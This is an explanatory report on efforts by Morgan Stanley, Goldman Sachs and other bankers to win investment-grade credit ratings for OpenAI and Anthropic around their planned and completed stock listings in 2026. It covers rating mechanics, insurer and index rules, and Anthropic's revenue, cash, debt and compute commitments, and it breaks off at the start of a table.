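# The push for investment-grade credit ratings for OpenAI and Anthropic

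## What was reported in September 2026, and what is an investment-grade rating?

A credit rating is an agency's opinion, written as a letter grade, of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts in full and on time. The ratings that most affect a large company's borrowing costs come from Moody's, S&P Global Ratings and Fitch. Each agency classes borrowers in the upper part of its scale as investment grade, which lenders take to mean fairly safe, and the rest as speculative grade, which traders also call high yield or junk.

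In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that bankers were pressing credit rating agencies to give investment-grade ratings to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once they had listed on the stock market. Anthropic listed in November. By early December OpenAI was still private, and none of the three main agencies had published a rating of either company.

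### The reports of 8 September

Semafor's *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (2026), a newsletter item of 8 September, briefly summarized the Financial Times report. Bankers for both companies, it said, wanted investment-grade ratings quickly to give the companies access to the corporate bond market, where large companies borrow from investors instead of from banks. Semafor did not name the banks. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI*, a comment piece published the same day in a trade publication for the debt markets, named Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs and quoted the Financial Times's word for what they were doing, "lobbying".

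The agencies had not made a decision. *Anthropic与OpenAI谋求上市即获投资级评级* (2026), a one-sentence bulletin on the Chinese financial portal 东方财富网, described them as cautious. The week before, S&P's analysts had expressed concern about the AI building boom, though they were writing about the sector and not these two companies. In the passage that Semafor quoted, they wrote that capital spending kept exceeding their expectations, that the financing was becoming less transparent and that returns "will take years to realize".

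The Chinese technology news outlet 钛媒体 reported in *投行争相游说国际评级机构，助力Anthropic与OpenAI争取“投资级”高信用评级* that bankers were lobbying S&P, Moody's and Fitch. The bankers granted that the technology changes fast and that computing power costs enormous sums up front, but argued that revenue growth, large cash reserves and strong demand outweigh both. The bulletin calls the rating they wanted top-tier, which overstates the aim. According to 鲍's article on the financial site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级*, the target was BBB-, the lowest investment grade on S&P's scale. The bankers wanted that grade for two loss-making companies. Oracle, a software company with more than $20 billion of annual operating profit, held the same grade after S&P cut its rating over the summer because of its data-centre debts.

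These accounts all rest on reporting by the Financial Times, which 鲍 attributes to people familiar with the matter. Semafor, GlobalCapital and 鲍 credit the newspaper, and the two shorter Chinese bulletins offer no source of their own, so the five outlets amount to one piece of evidence. The reports describe what bankers were doing in private, and none records a public request by OpenAI or Anthropic for any grade. However, 东方财富网 does say the banks were acting on the companies' behalf, and it would be strange for a bank to press an agency against its client's wishes.

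The two banks also had their own reasons. In June The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic had chosen Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs to lead its share sale, and that OpenAI was preparing one with the same two banks plus Citigroup and JPMorgan. The fees for such work are large. When SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, listed in June, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs each received $100 million of the $500 million in fees, according to Private Banker International. A client that can borrow more cheaply with an investment-grade rating will probably sell more bonds, and pay banks to arrange the sales. Still, investment banks routinely put clients' cases to the rating agencies, and the reports allege nothing improper.

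### Shares, bonds, and why a company would want both

An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public on a stock exchange. The buyers become part-owners, and the company does not have to repay them or promise them a fixed income. They gain if the business becomes more valuable and can lose everything if it fails.

A bond is a loan that the borrower splits into units investors can trade. For example, if a company sells a ten-year bond for $1,000 at 5% interest, the buyer receives $50 a year for ten years and then the $1,000 back. These payments don't increase, however well the company does. If the company goes bankrupt, bondholders are paid before shareholders and usually recover part of their money.

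So a lender has little to gain from a brilliant future and a good deal to lose from a bad one, and this is why a company can excite the stock market and worry the bond market at the same moment. GlobalCapital makes the point about the AI developers directly. A high share price comforts lenders, but a company cannot repay debt with it. Repayment takes free cash flow, meaning the cash that the business brings in minus what it spends on long-lived assets. (A company with a high share price can of course sell more shares and repay lenders with the proceeds, which is one source of the comfort. It may find that harder in just the conditions where lenders most need it.)

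One reason to borrow straight after selling shares is that even a record share sale covers only a fraction of spending at this scale. Anthropic itself sold about 956 million shares in its IPO at $83 each, raising $79.4 billion before fees. A Semafor column earlier in the year put the company's planned purchases of chips from Google and Broadcom at $200 billion, two and a half times as much, and said Anthropic would need to borrow to afford them.

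The alternative is to sell more shares, which existing owners dislike. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) gave a valuation of $1.5 trillion for the company. At that valuation, raising another $80 billion in stock would give new shareholders about 5% of Anthropic and of its future earnings. Interest on a loan ends once the company has repaid it, and American companies can deduct much of that interest from taxable profit. Owners who expect fast growth would rather pay 5% or 6% a year than give up a share of that growth. The danger of borrowing is that the company must pay interest even in bad years.

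Listing also makes borrowing easier because it gives the company a lot of cash and requires it to publish accounts that lenders can read. GlobalCapital reported that SpaceX raised $86 billion in its IPO and sought $20 billion from bond investors ten days later.

### The rating scale

S&P and Fitch use the same letters. Moody's uses slightly different ones, but investors treat the three scales as equivalent, row by row.

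| S&P and Fitch | Moody's | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | Aaa | Investment grade |
| AA+, AA, AA- | Aa1, Aa2, Aa3 | Investment grade |
| A+, A, A- | A1, A2, A3 | Investment grade |
| BBB+, BBB, BBB- | Baa1, Baa2, Baa3 | Investment grade |
| *the line* | *the line* | *BBB- / Baa3 above, BB+ / Ba1 below* |
| BB+, BB, BB- | Ba1, Ba2, Ba3 | Speculative grade |
| B+, B, B- | B1, B2, B3 | Speculative grade |
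| CCC+ and lower | Caa1 and lower | Speculative grade |

Each step on the rating scale is a notch, so the drop from BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, to BB+ is one notch. Agencies often disagree by a notch or so about the same company. When SpaceX came to the bond market, Moody's rated it Baa1, S&P BBB+ and Fitch BBB, which puts Fitch one notch below the other two. According to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026), the smaller agency KBRA has already graded Anthropic BB+, and the investment firm Blackstone has told its investors that a rating below investment grade could follow the IPO.

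The bankers wanted an issuer rating, which grades the company as a whole. A particular bond or loan can have a different grade from the company behind it. Its grade may be higher if the borrower pledges good collateral or a stronger company guarantees the payments, and lower if other lenders have first claim. Some debt in the AI sector already has very high ratings. GlobalCapital mentions a triple-A rated deal by TechCore, a vehicle of the investment firm GI Partners. The deal is backed by a single redeveloped data centre in Illinois, and its rating does not apply to any AI developer.

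Most issuer ratings also come with a positive, stable or negative outlook, which indicates which way the agency thinks the grade may move over the next year or two. A negative outlook does not commit the agency to a downgrade. After a sudden event, such as a large takeover, the agency can instead put the rating under formal review, and it usually decides within a few months. For a company rated BBB-, the outlook matters nearly as much as the grade, because a downgrade of even one notch would lower its rating to junk.

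### How often BBB and BB borrowers default

S&P publishes an annual study of defaults among the companies it rates, with records back to 1981. On average, roughly 1.5% of companies in the BBB category default within five years and about 3% within ten. In the BB category, the figures are about 6% and 11%. These figures are rounded, but the averages change little from year to year because the record is so long.

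S&P takes all the companies that held a given grade at the start of a year, counts how many defaulted over the following years, including any that were downgraded first, and averages the results over all the starting years. Default includes bankruptcy, missed payments, and exchanges in which a struggling company gets its lenders to accept less than it promised them.

A common rule of thumb for unsecured bonds is that lenders lose 60 cents on the dollar when a borrower defaults. With a five-year default rate of 1.5%, a BBB borrower's expected loss is then roughly 1.5% × 0.6 = 0.9% of the loan, or a little under 0.2% a year. For a BB borrower, it is 6% × 0.6 = 3.6%, or about 0.7% a year. A lender who cared only about average losses would therefore want around half a percentage point more interest each year from the BB company. Real lenders also want compensation for the risk that many borrowers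 default at once, as happens in recessions.

The averages cover whole categories, each three notches wide, so the difference between a BBB- company and a BB+ company is smaller than the difference between the BBB and BB averages. The companies in the record are also mostly established businesses, and very few were young, unprofitable and worth around a trillion dollars. The record is therefore a good guide to what BBB has meant in the past, but it is much less useful for judging whether an AI developer belongs in that category.

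### From the first filings to Anthropic's listing

OpenAI and Anthropic both began the IPO process by confidentially sending a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator. The regulator comments on the draft before the public sees the document.

- 1 June 2026: Anthropic files confidentially. Fortune (2026) noted that it had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, passing OpenAI's for the first time.
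- About 8 June: OpenAI follows, a week behind, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Can OpenAI and Anthropic Deliver on IPO Hype?* (2026). Its latest valuation, from March, was $852 billion. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic's move had caught it off guard.
- 8 September: the Financial Times reports the bankers' lobbying for investment-grade ratings.
- 26 October: Anthropic files its prospectus publicly.
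- 18 November: Anthropic (2026) announces a price of $83 a share for 980 million shares. Krudy gives the expected range as $70 to $78 and the original size as 825 million shares. Of the $81 billion total, about $2 billion goes to existing shareholders who are selling, and the rest to the company. The underwriting banks also receive a 30-day option on 147 million more shares, worth $12.2 billion at the offer price.
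- 19 November: the shares begin trading on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT.

OpenAI has not yet gone public, and the expected date has slipped. In June Bloomberg Tax expected both companies to go public as soon as the autumn. *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that on 19 August OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees it would be a public company in 2027, if not sooner. By early November OpenAI was no longer saying "sooner". Its president, Greg Brockman, told a Wall Street Journal conference that it expected to be ready in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the most recent date, the first half of 2027. OpenAI is also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation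 of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

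## What would an investment-grade rating change?

A downgrade from BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, to BB+ tends to raise a company's borrowing costs more than the downgrades on either side of it, even though the added risk of default is about the same. This is because investors, regulators and the publishers of bond indexes have written the investment-grade cutoff into their rules. A company that falls below it loses many potential lenders, whatever they think of its business, while one that slips from A to A- keeps nearly all of them.

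### Pension funds and bond funds

Most large pension funds hire outside managers to run their bonds under a mandate, a contract that lists what the fund may own. A typical investment-grade mandate requires bonds rated BBB- or better, perhaps with an allowance of 5% or 10% for lower grades, and names an index the pension fund will use to judge the results. Mutual funds set similar limits in their prospectuses. Under a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on fund names, a US fund with "investment-grade bond" in its name must also keep at least 80% of its assets in such bonds.

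A manager with this kind of mandate may be quite sure that a BB+ company will repay and still be unable to buy its bonds. Press accounts of Anthropic's financing describe the same limits. 高 (2026) writes in *黑石：Anthropic在IPO后或只能获得“垃圾”评级* that many insurers and pension funds must hold mainly investment-grade debt or cap their junk holdings. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reports in *AI巨头，或获垃圾级评级* (2026) that such rules prevent many of them from owning much junk-rated debt. 许 (2026) writes in *Anthropic信用评级曝光* that the main benefit to Anthropic of reaching investment grade is cheaper access to money from life insurers and pension funds.

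Many of these limits apply to the bond, not to the company that uses the money. When the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees debt that pays for Anthropic's chips, that debt can have an investment-grade rating, and a pension fund that has no room for Anthropic's own bonds can buy it. An investment-grade rating for Anthropic would let the same funds buy debt that only Anthropic has promised to repay.

### The capital that insurers hold

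Life insurers buy many long-dated corporate bonds because they owe policyholders money decades from now. State regulators require them to hold capital, meaning assets beyond what they expect to owe, in proportion to the risks they take. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the US state regulators, sets a capital charge for each grade of bond. The table shows some of the charges for life insurers that the NAIC adopted in 2021, before adjustments for tax and diversification.

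| Rating | NAIC class | Capital charge, % of the bond's value | Increase from the grade above |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBB+ | 2.A | 1.261 | 0.245 |
| BBB | 2.B | 1.523 | 0.262 |
| BBB- | 2.C | 2.168 | 0.645 |
| BB+ | 3.A | 3.151 | 0.983 |
| BB | 3.B | 4.537 | 1.386 |
| BB- | 3.C | 6.017 | 1.480 |

An American life insurer's capital charge on $1 billion of bonds rises by nearly half between BBB- and BB+, from $21.7 million to $31.5 million, and each of the next two steps down adds a larger amount. Before 2021, the NAIC sorted bonds into six broad classes, and the charge more than tripled at the investment-grade line, from about 1.3% to about 4.5%. Some people still call the line a capital cliff for these insurers, but that describes the old system.

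The extra capital also costs the insurer relatively little. Suppose an insurer aims to hold four times the required amount, and its shareholders want a return on that capital 5 percentage points higher than the insurer can earn by investing it. The step from BBB- to BB+ then costs the insurer 0.983% × 4 × 5%, or about 0.2% of the bond's value a year, so it would ask the BB+ company for roughly that much more interest.

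Other insurance rules do depend on whether a bond is investment grade. The NAIC's model investment law, which states adopt in varying forms, limits a life insurer's speculative-grade holdings to 20% of its assets. Property and casualty insurers can generally value investment-grade bonds at close to what they paid, but they must write down a lower-rated bond if its market price falls below that. A drop in the price of a BB+ bond can therefore reduce such an insurer's reported capital even if the borrower never misses a payment. In the European Union, the capital charge itself rises under the standard formula, from 12.5% of the value of a five-year BBB bond to 22.5% for a five-year BB bond.

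Still, US insurers are far below the 20% limit. Around 95% of the bonds they own are investment grade. Their own investment policies probably keep most of them from buying more BB+ debt. A board can change its policy more easily than a legislature can change a law, but boards rarely do so for one borrower.

The NAIC accepts ratings from the smaller agencies KBRA and Morningstar DBRS, and when a bond has two ratings it uses the lower. According to 高, KBRA gave BB+ to the junior debt in Anthropic's latest chip financing, which ranks behind the senior loans for repayment, and Morningstar DBRS gave it BB. A life insurer that bought this debt on those two ratings would therefore treat it as BB and face a charge of 4.5%.

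### When the agencies disagree

An index fund buys the bonds in its index, and managers of other bond funds are reluctant to stray far from the index they are measured against. The two main publishers of US corporate bond indexes, Bloomberg and ICE, consider only ratings from Moody's, S&P and Fitch, so KBRA's grade has no effect on their indexes. Bloomberg uses the middle rating if all three agencies rate a bond, the lower if only two do, and the single rating if only one does. ICE converts the ratings to numbers, averages them and rounds to the nearest grade.

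| The three agencies' ratings | Bloomberg | ICE |
|---|---|---|
| BBB-, BBB-, BB+ | Investment grade | Investment grade |
| BBB-, BBB-, BB | Investment grade | High yield |
| BBB, BB+, BB+ | High yield | Investment grade |

ICE averages the ratings as numbers, counting down from AAA as 1, so BBB is 9, BBB- is 10, BB+ is 11 and BB is 12. For its second result, the average of 10, 10 and 12 is 10.67, which rounds to 11, or BB+. In the third row, the average of 9, 11 and 11 is 10.33, which rounds to 10, or BBB-.

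Anthropic and OpenAI therefore don't need all three agencies to agree. Two investment-grade ratings out of three would put a company's bonds into Bloomberg's index whatever the third agency thought. But if the company went to only two agencies, it would need both. (Strictly, the publishers look at the rating of each bond, but an ordinary unsecured bond usually has the same grade as its issuer.)

This gives bankers a good reason to approach all three agencies, as they reportedly did. If Moody's and S&P disagree about whether a company is investment grade, Fitch's rating decides. *Tiebreaker* (2012), a study of American corporate bonds by Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, found that Fitch's rating was associated with lower borrowing costs mainly when it moved a bond into investment grade. Elsewhere on the scale, a third rating made little difference. If Fitch were supplying new information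 about companies, one would expect its ratings to matter at every grade, so the result suggests that investors were responding to the rules.

### Could the high-yield market supply the money?

The US market for investment-grade corporate bonds is worth about $8.6 trillion, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026). The high-yield market is roughly $1.5 trillion. In 2024, companies sold more than $1.5 trillion of investment-grade bonds in the United States and around $300 billion of high-yield bonds.

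A company with $50 billion of bonds outstanding would make up 0.6% of the investment-grade market, and few funds would hesitate to own their share. It would make up 3.3% of the high-yield market, where many funds follow versions of the indexes that cap any one company at 2%, or $30 billion in a market of this size. A manager who follows a capped index could ignore the other $20 billion without taking any risk relative to the benchmark, so the company would have to pay more interest to sell those bonds.

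The largest bond sales have also been much bigger in the investment-grade market. Verizon, the American telephone company, sold $49 billion of investment-grade bonds in a single sale in 2013, a record that stood for more than a decade. In high yield, the largest sale for many years was by the French cable company Numericable, which raised about $11 billion in dollars and euros in 2014. But even the investment-grade market can struggle to absorb a big sale by a new kind of borrower. *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级”* (董, 2026) reports that SpaceX sold $25 billion of investment-grade bonds in June 2026, and that their price then fell, which alarmed traders.

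No one has shown that high-yield funds would lend a single company $36 billion in new money. Ford had about that much in bonds outstanding when it lost its investment-grade rating in March 2020, and the high-yield market absorbed them. But Ford had already sold those bonds to investment-grade buyers and spent the money. High-yield funds bought them second-hand, at reduced prices.

How much the AI developers need to borrow depends on how fast their revenue grows, which nobody knows. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic has contracted to pay $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, mostly for computing. If, as a rough test, it raised a quarter of that by selling bonds, it would owe about $113 billion. That would be 1.3% of the investment-grade market but 7.5% of the high-yield market, nearly four times the usual cap.

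The high-yield bond market could probably supply a first sale of $10 billion or even $20 billion, given how many investors want a stake in AI, but it could not fund a $100 billion programme alone. A company without an investment-grade rating would have to combine several sources. It could use leveraged loans (loans to lower-rated companies that banks arrange and sell on) and private credit funds, each a market about as large as high-yield bonds. It could also keep borrowing with guarantees from stronger companies, or sell more shares. Anthropic has already done some of this, but each source has its own terms and limit.

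### The difference in interest on $50 billion

The spread on a bond is the extra interest the borrower pays above a benchmark, here the rate on US government bonds of similar length. Spreads change daily. Toward the end of 2025, a calm period when investors were asking for little extra interest, ICE's indexes showed average spreads of about 1 percentage point for BBB companies and 1.8 points for BB companies. At those levels, a BB company with $50 billion of debt would pay about $400 million a year more than a BBB company with the same debt.

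Those spreads were unusually narrow. The averages since the late 1990s are closer to 2 points for BBB and 3.5 for BB, a gap of 1.5 points, or $750 million a year on $50 billion of bonds. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the gap briefly exceeded 3 points. A BB-rated company that had to sell $50 billion of bonds in such a month would pay over $1.5 billion a year more than a BBB-rated one, if it could find buyers. The interest on fixed-rate bonds it had already sold would not change. This is one reason to want the rating early, while markets are calm enough to borrow at lower rates.

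Like the default rates, these averages are for categories three notches apart. If the late-2025 gap were spread evenly, one notch would be worth about 0.27 percentage points, or $133 million a year on $50 billion. The notch at the investment-grade line is probably worth more, and there is some evidence that rules are the cause. US investment regulations did not recognise the ratings of Dominion Bond Rating Service, the Canadian agency that is now Morningstar DBRS, until the SEC certified the agency in 2003. Certification let investors use its ratings to satisfy the regulations but did not make those ratings any better informed. Kisgen and Strahan's *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (2010) found that yields then moved toward the newly certified ratings. Where Dominion rated a company one notch higher than other agencies did, the company's borrowing cost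 fell by 0.39 percentage points. The effect was larger near the investment-grade line.

On $50 billion, 0.39 percentage points comes to $195 million a year. The effect may be weaker now than in 2003, because Congress told federal agencies after the 2008 financial crisis to remove references to ratings from their own rules. But private mandates and index rules still use ratings much as they did.

An AI developer may not pay the average spread for its grade, either. In Anthropic's first large chip financing, lenders accepted 5.75% on the debt that Broadcom guaranteed and wanted about 8.5% on the junior debt that relied on Anthropic, according to 许. On $50 billion of debt, that 2.75-point gap would cost almost $1.4 billion a year. The gap far overstates the rating's value because it compares a junior claim on a young company with a senior claim on a well-established one. But it suggests that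 investors have not been treating Anthropic as a typical BB+ borrower.

Anthropic could afford even the larger of these sums. 许 puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so $400 million is a little over two days of sales. For a company growing this fast, the amount it can borrow matters more than a percentage point of interest. After AI shares fell at the end of October, a technology fund manager quoted by 高 likewise said the key was whether Anthropic could get credit, and only then mentioned that credit would cost more without the rating.

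### Anthropic's $15 billion credit line

One of Anthropic's contracts already has terms that depend on the rating. In September 2026 the company completed a five-year, $15 billion revolving credit facility with a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley. A revolving credit facility works somewhat like a credit card. The company can borrow up to the limit, repay and borrow again, and it normally pays a small fee on the unused amount.

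A year earlier, Anthropic had arranged a $2.5 billion credit line from seven banks. Outlook Business, citing Bloomberg, reported over the summer that the company was aiming for about $10 billion and might go higher. Anthropic asked its most active lenders for around $1.25 billion each, the next tier for close to $1 billion and the rest for $750 million or less. At $1.25 billion each, it would take twelve banks to reach $15 billion. OpenAI had a similar but smaller credit line, which passed $5 billion after Bank of America added $520 million.

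董 describes two terms in Anthropic's agreement that depend on its rating. The first is the interest rate, which is a benchmark rate plus a margin of 0.75 percentage points at an A rating or 1.25 points at BBB-. If Anthropic drew the whole $15 billion, the margin would cost $112.5 million a year at A and $187.5 million at BBB-, a difference of $75 million.

A and BBB- are four notches apart, but both are investment grade, so the $75 million measures the value of a strong investment-grade rating over a marginal one, not the value of reaching investment grade. Anthropic would also pay the difference only on money it had drawn from the credit line, which is mostly a reserve for emergencies. It has little reason to draw any, since it reportedly had over $112 billion in cash in late October.

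The margins also reflect more than credit risk. Outlook Business explains that banks that lend more on a credit line before a big share sale often get a more prominent role in the sale and the fees that come with it. The expansion had caught the attention of several banks hoping for roles in Anthropic's IPO. A bank in that position may accept a lower margin than a pension fund would on a bond from the same company.

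The second term is worth more to Anthropic. The banks' loans are secured, so if the company defaults, the banks can take the assets it has pledged before other lenders get anything from them. According to 董, the banks will release the guarantees and the collateral if at least two of the main agencies rate Anthropic investment grade. Radar Digital, drawing on the final prospectus, gives the same test and names the three agencies as Moody's, S&P and Fitch, but says that certain "guarantees and restrictions" fall away, subject to conditions. The agreement is public as one of the 33 exhibits to the registration statement that Anthropic filed in October, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, and its wording would settle what the banks release.

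The release of collateral that followed an investment-grade rating would matter to future bondholders as well as to Anthropic. It would make the company's unsecured bonds somewhat safer, because banks would no longer be repaid first from its best assets. Suppose Anthropic went bankrupt owing $15 billion to banks with a claim on those assets and $50 billion to ordinary bondholders, and the assets were worth $30 billion and were all it had. The banks would take their $15 billion first, and the bondholders would share the remaining $15 billion, recovering 30 cents on the dollar. Without the collateral, banks and bondholders would share the $30 billion in proportion to what they were owed, and everyone would recover about 46 cents.

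The two-agency test is close to Bloomberg's index rule, but they differ when only one agency has rated the company. The lowest investment-grade rating from Moody's alone would satisfy the index rule but not the banks' test. If two agencies grant investment grade and the third refuses, both tests are met, and Anthropic would join the index and get its collateral released at about the same time.

The agreement shows that both sides thought an investment-grade rating was possible within five years, but not that they thought it was likely soon after the IPO. 董 reasonably reads the clause as an implicit sign that Anthropic wants the rating, even though its prospectus contains almost nothing on the subject. But clauses of this kind are common in loans to companies that hope to move up the scale, and they cost the banks nothing unless the upgrade comes.

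## How much do the two companies earn, hold and owe?

Anthropic had roughly $249 billion in cash and short-term investments after its November 2026 share sale, before subtracting fees and the cash it used in the autumn. It had also signed contracts to spend $900.9 billion by 2045, mostly on computing. Its ability to pay depends on very fast-growing revenue from customers who could leave at short notice. OpenAI appears to have lower revenue than Anthropic and far larger losses, but it has published no accounts.

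### Anthropic's revenue and operating result

Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, gave results only to the end of June. An amendment on 2 November added the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the quarter's revenue as $16.956 billion, slightly more than the $16.8 billion in October's press reports and twelve times that of a year earlier. The table shows unaudited figures for the first three quarters of 2026. Some first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.

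| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Compute costs as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | Loss of $1.7 billion | About 70% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | Profit of $974 million | 48% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | Loss of $567 million | 58% |

The operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business, before interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on two items. It bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity booked years ahead. It also took a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' charitable donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

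Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating profit, which excludes the donation charge and employees' share-based pay. It was $2.463 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that the adjusted margin fell from 19% of revenue to 15%. A lender has less reason than a shareholder to object to these adjustments, because issuing shares dilutes existing owners but doesn't use cash that could repay debt.

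The rise in computing costs is harder to dismiss. Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026) reports that they rose from 48% to 58% of revenue. Quarterly compute costs grew by about $4.3 billion and revenue by $5.4 billion, so nearly 80 cents of each extra dollar of revenue went on computing. If the cause was a temporary shortage of cheap capacity, margins should recover as Anthropic's long-term contracts begin. But the company also said that price cuts and discounts had reduced the quarter's revenue growth by about $600 million, which cheaper data centres would not fix.

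Growth slowed too, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, calls the reason for the slowdown the biggest open question about the company's finances. One quarter of data isn't enough to answer it. Growth of 47% in three months is still very fast, and for part of that time Anthropic may have lacked the computing capacity to serve every customer.

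### How firmly customers have committed

About 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from services billed by use, and most of the rest came from subscriptions. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than two months' sales at the third-quarter pace.

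So far the flexibility has worked in Anthropic's favor. At the end of September, the customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then, a net revenue retention of about 900%. About 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million over the previous twelve months. Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which would make its income easier to predict but reduce what it earns on each sale.

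Anthropic depends on a few much larger companies for many of its sales. In the first half of 2026, 48% of its revenue came through cloud providers' online marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their own customers, and they also rent computers to Anthropic and compete with it.

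### Why the $80.7 billion loss used little cash

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, nearly five times its revenue. About $72.4 billion of this came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Such changes also accounted for $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter.

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic's notes between 2023 and 2025. The amount reported as still owed is $6.2 billion, probably because Amazon had already exchanged some of its notes for shares. Anthropic records the notes as a debt at their current market value. When the company becomes more valuable, the shares Amazon can claim are worth more, so the recorded debt rises. Accounting rules treat the increase as an expense.

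*Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) shows how much the value of Amazon's notes depends on Anthropic's share price. The notes convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares. Those shares would be worth $136.2 billion at $74 each, the middle of the price range first proposed for the IPO, and are worth $152.8 billion at the final price of $83. The higher price added $16.6 billion to the value of Amazon's claim without increasing the cash Anthropic owed Amazon.

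The first-half loss came from a larger rise of the same kind. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon had valued its notes at $42.2 billion when investors valued the whole company at $380 billion. By the end of May, Anthropic's valuation was $965 billion. If the notes had risen in proportion, they would have been worth about $107 billion, a gain for Amazon of $65 billion. (The true gain would be somewhat smaller, because Anthropic issued new shares in between.)

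A lender can mostly ignore this loss. Mowshowitz (2026) calls the notes "already de facto converted" in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If Amazon can choose between shares and repayment of $6.2 billion, it would do better to take the shares unless their price fell below about $3.40, which is 96% below the IPO price. If the shares fell that far, Anthropic would have more serious problems than repaying Amazon. Once the notes convert, the debt disappears from the accounts and future rises in the share price stop producing losses.

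The revaluation accounts for $72.4 billion of the net loss, and the first-half operating loss accounts for another $693 million. That leaves around $7.7 billion of other charges. A lender would want to know how much of that was cash.

### Anthropic's cash and existing debt

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's first-half cash flow at $3.9 billion. If that is cash from operations, subtracting the $482 million spent on property and equipment leaves about $3.4 billion of free cash flow. Few young companies growing this fast generate any. But the figure predates the third quarter's jump in compute costs and nearly all of the payments under the new contracts.

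Anthropic had $146.6 billion of liquidity at the end of September, including an unused $15 billion credit line, according to Nolan. Without the credit line, it had about $131.6 billion in cash and short-term investments. Reports of $112.4 billion refer to cash at the end of June, and the difference may come from short-term investments, money raised over the summer, or both. Williams found that even in June, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with larger reserves.

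Two share sales nearly doubled Anthropic's reserve. In the first, the banks exercised their full option to buy extra shares, which raised Anthropic's own proceeds from the $79.4 billion announced at pricing to $91.6 billion. Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares in a private placement to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). Adding the $117.6 billion from both sales to the September balance gives the $249 billion at the start of this section.

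All seven buyers in the private placement supply Anthropic, which will spend much of their investment on chips and computing. Anthropic does not have to repay the money. But if AI spending fell, these suppliers would lose sales just as Anthropic lost revenue, and they might be unable to invest again.

Anthropic also has funding that it has not yet received. Amazon had $15 billion left to provide under a $20 billion financing facility at the end of June. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo, so Anthropic might not receive that money in years when its sales disappoint.

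Anthropic's largest debt in the exhibits to the prospectus is $42 billion of notes, arranged with Broadcom, that cover the rent on chips. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash as it accrues. If the full $42 billion stayed outstanding for five years, it would grow to about $65 billion. Deferring the interest protects cash flow in the early years but increases what Anthropic must repay later, so a healthy cash flow in 2027 would be weaker evidence of creditworthiness than it looks.

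### What the $900.9 billion covers

Anthropic rents nearly all of its computing capacity. Its signed leases that had not yet begun rose from about $50.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $321.4 billion six months later, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Over the same period, its purchase commitments, or promises to buy at least a minimum amount of a service, rose from $54.6 billion to $265.6 billion. New and amended agreements after June added about $245 billion.

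Under American accounting rules, a company records a lease as a liability only when it can start using the asset, and these leases begin between 2026 and 2028. A promise to buy cloud computing usually stays off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers. Anthropic's recorded debt in June therefore left out most of what it had promised to pay.

Press accounts gave very different totals for Anthropic's compute commitments, partly because the October filing left the overall figure blank. Kahn reported cloud purchases with and without chip leases. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) totals the minimum payments to three suppliers. The two largest totals come from Anthropic's amendments. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the later one.

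| Total | Filing | What it counts |
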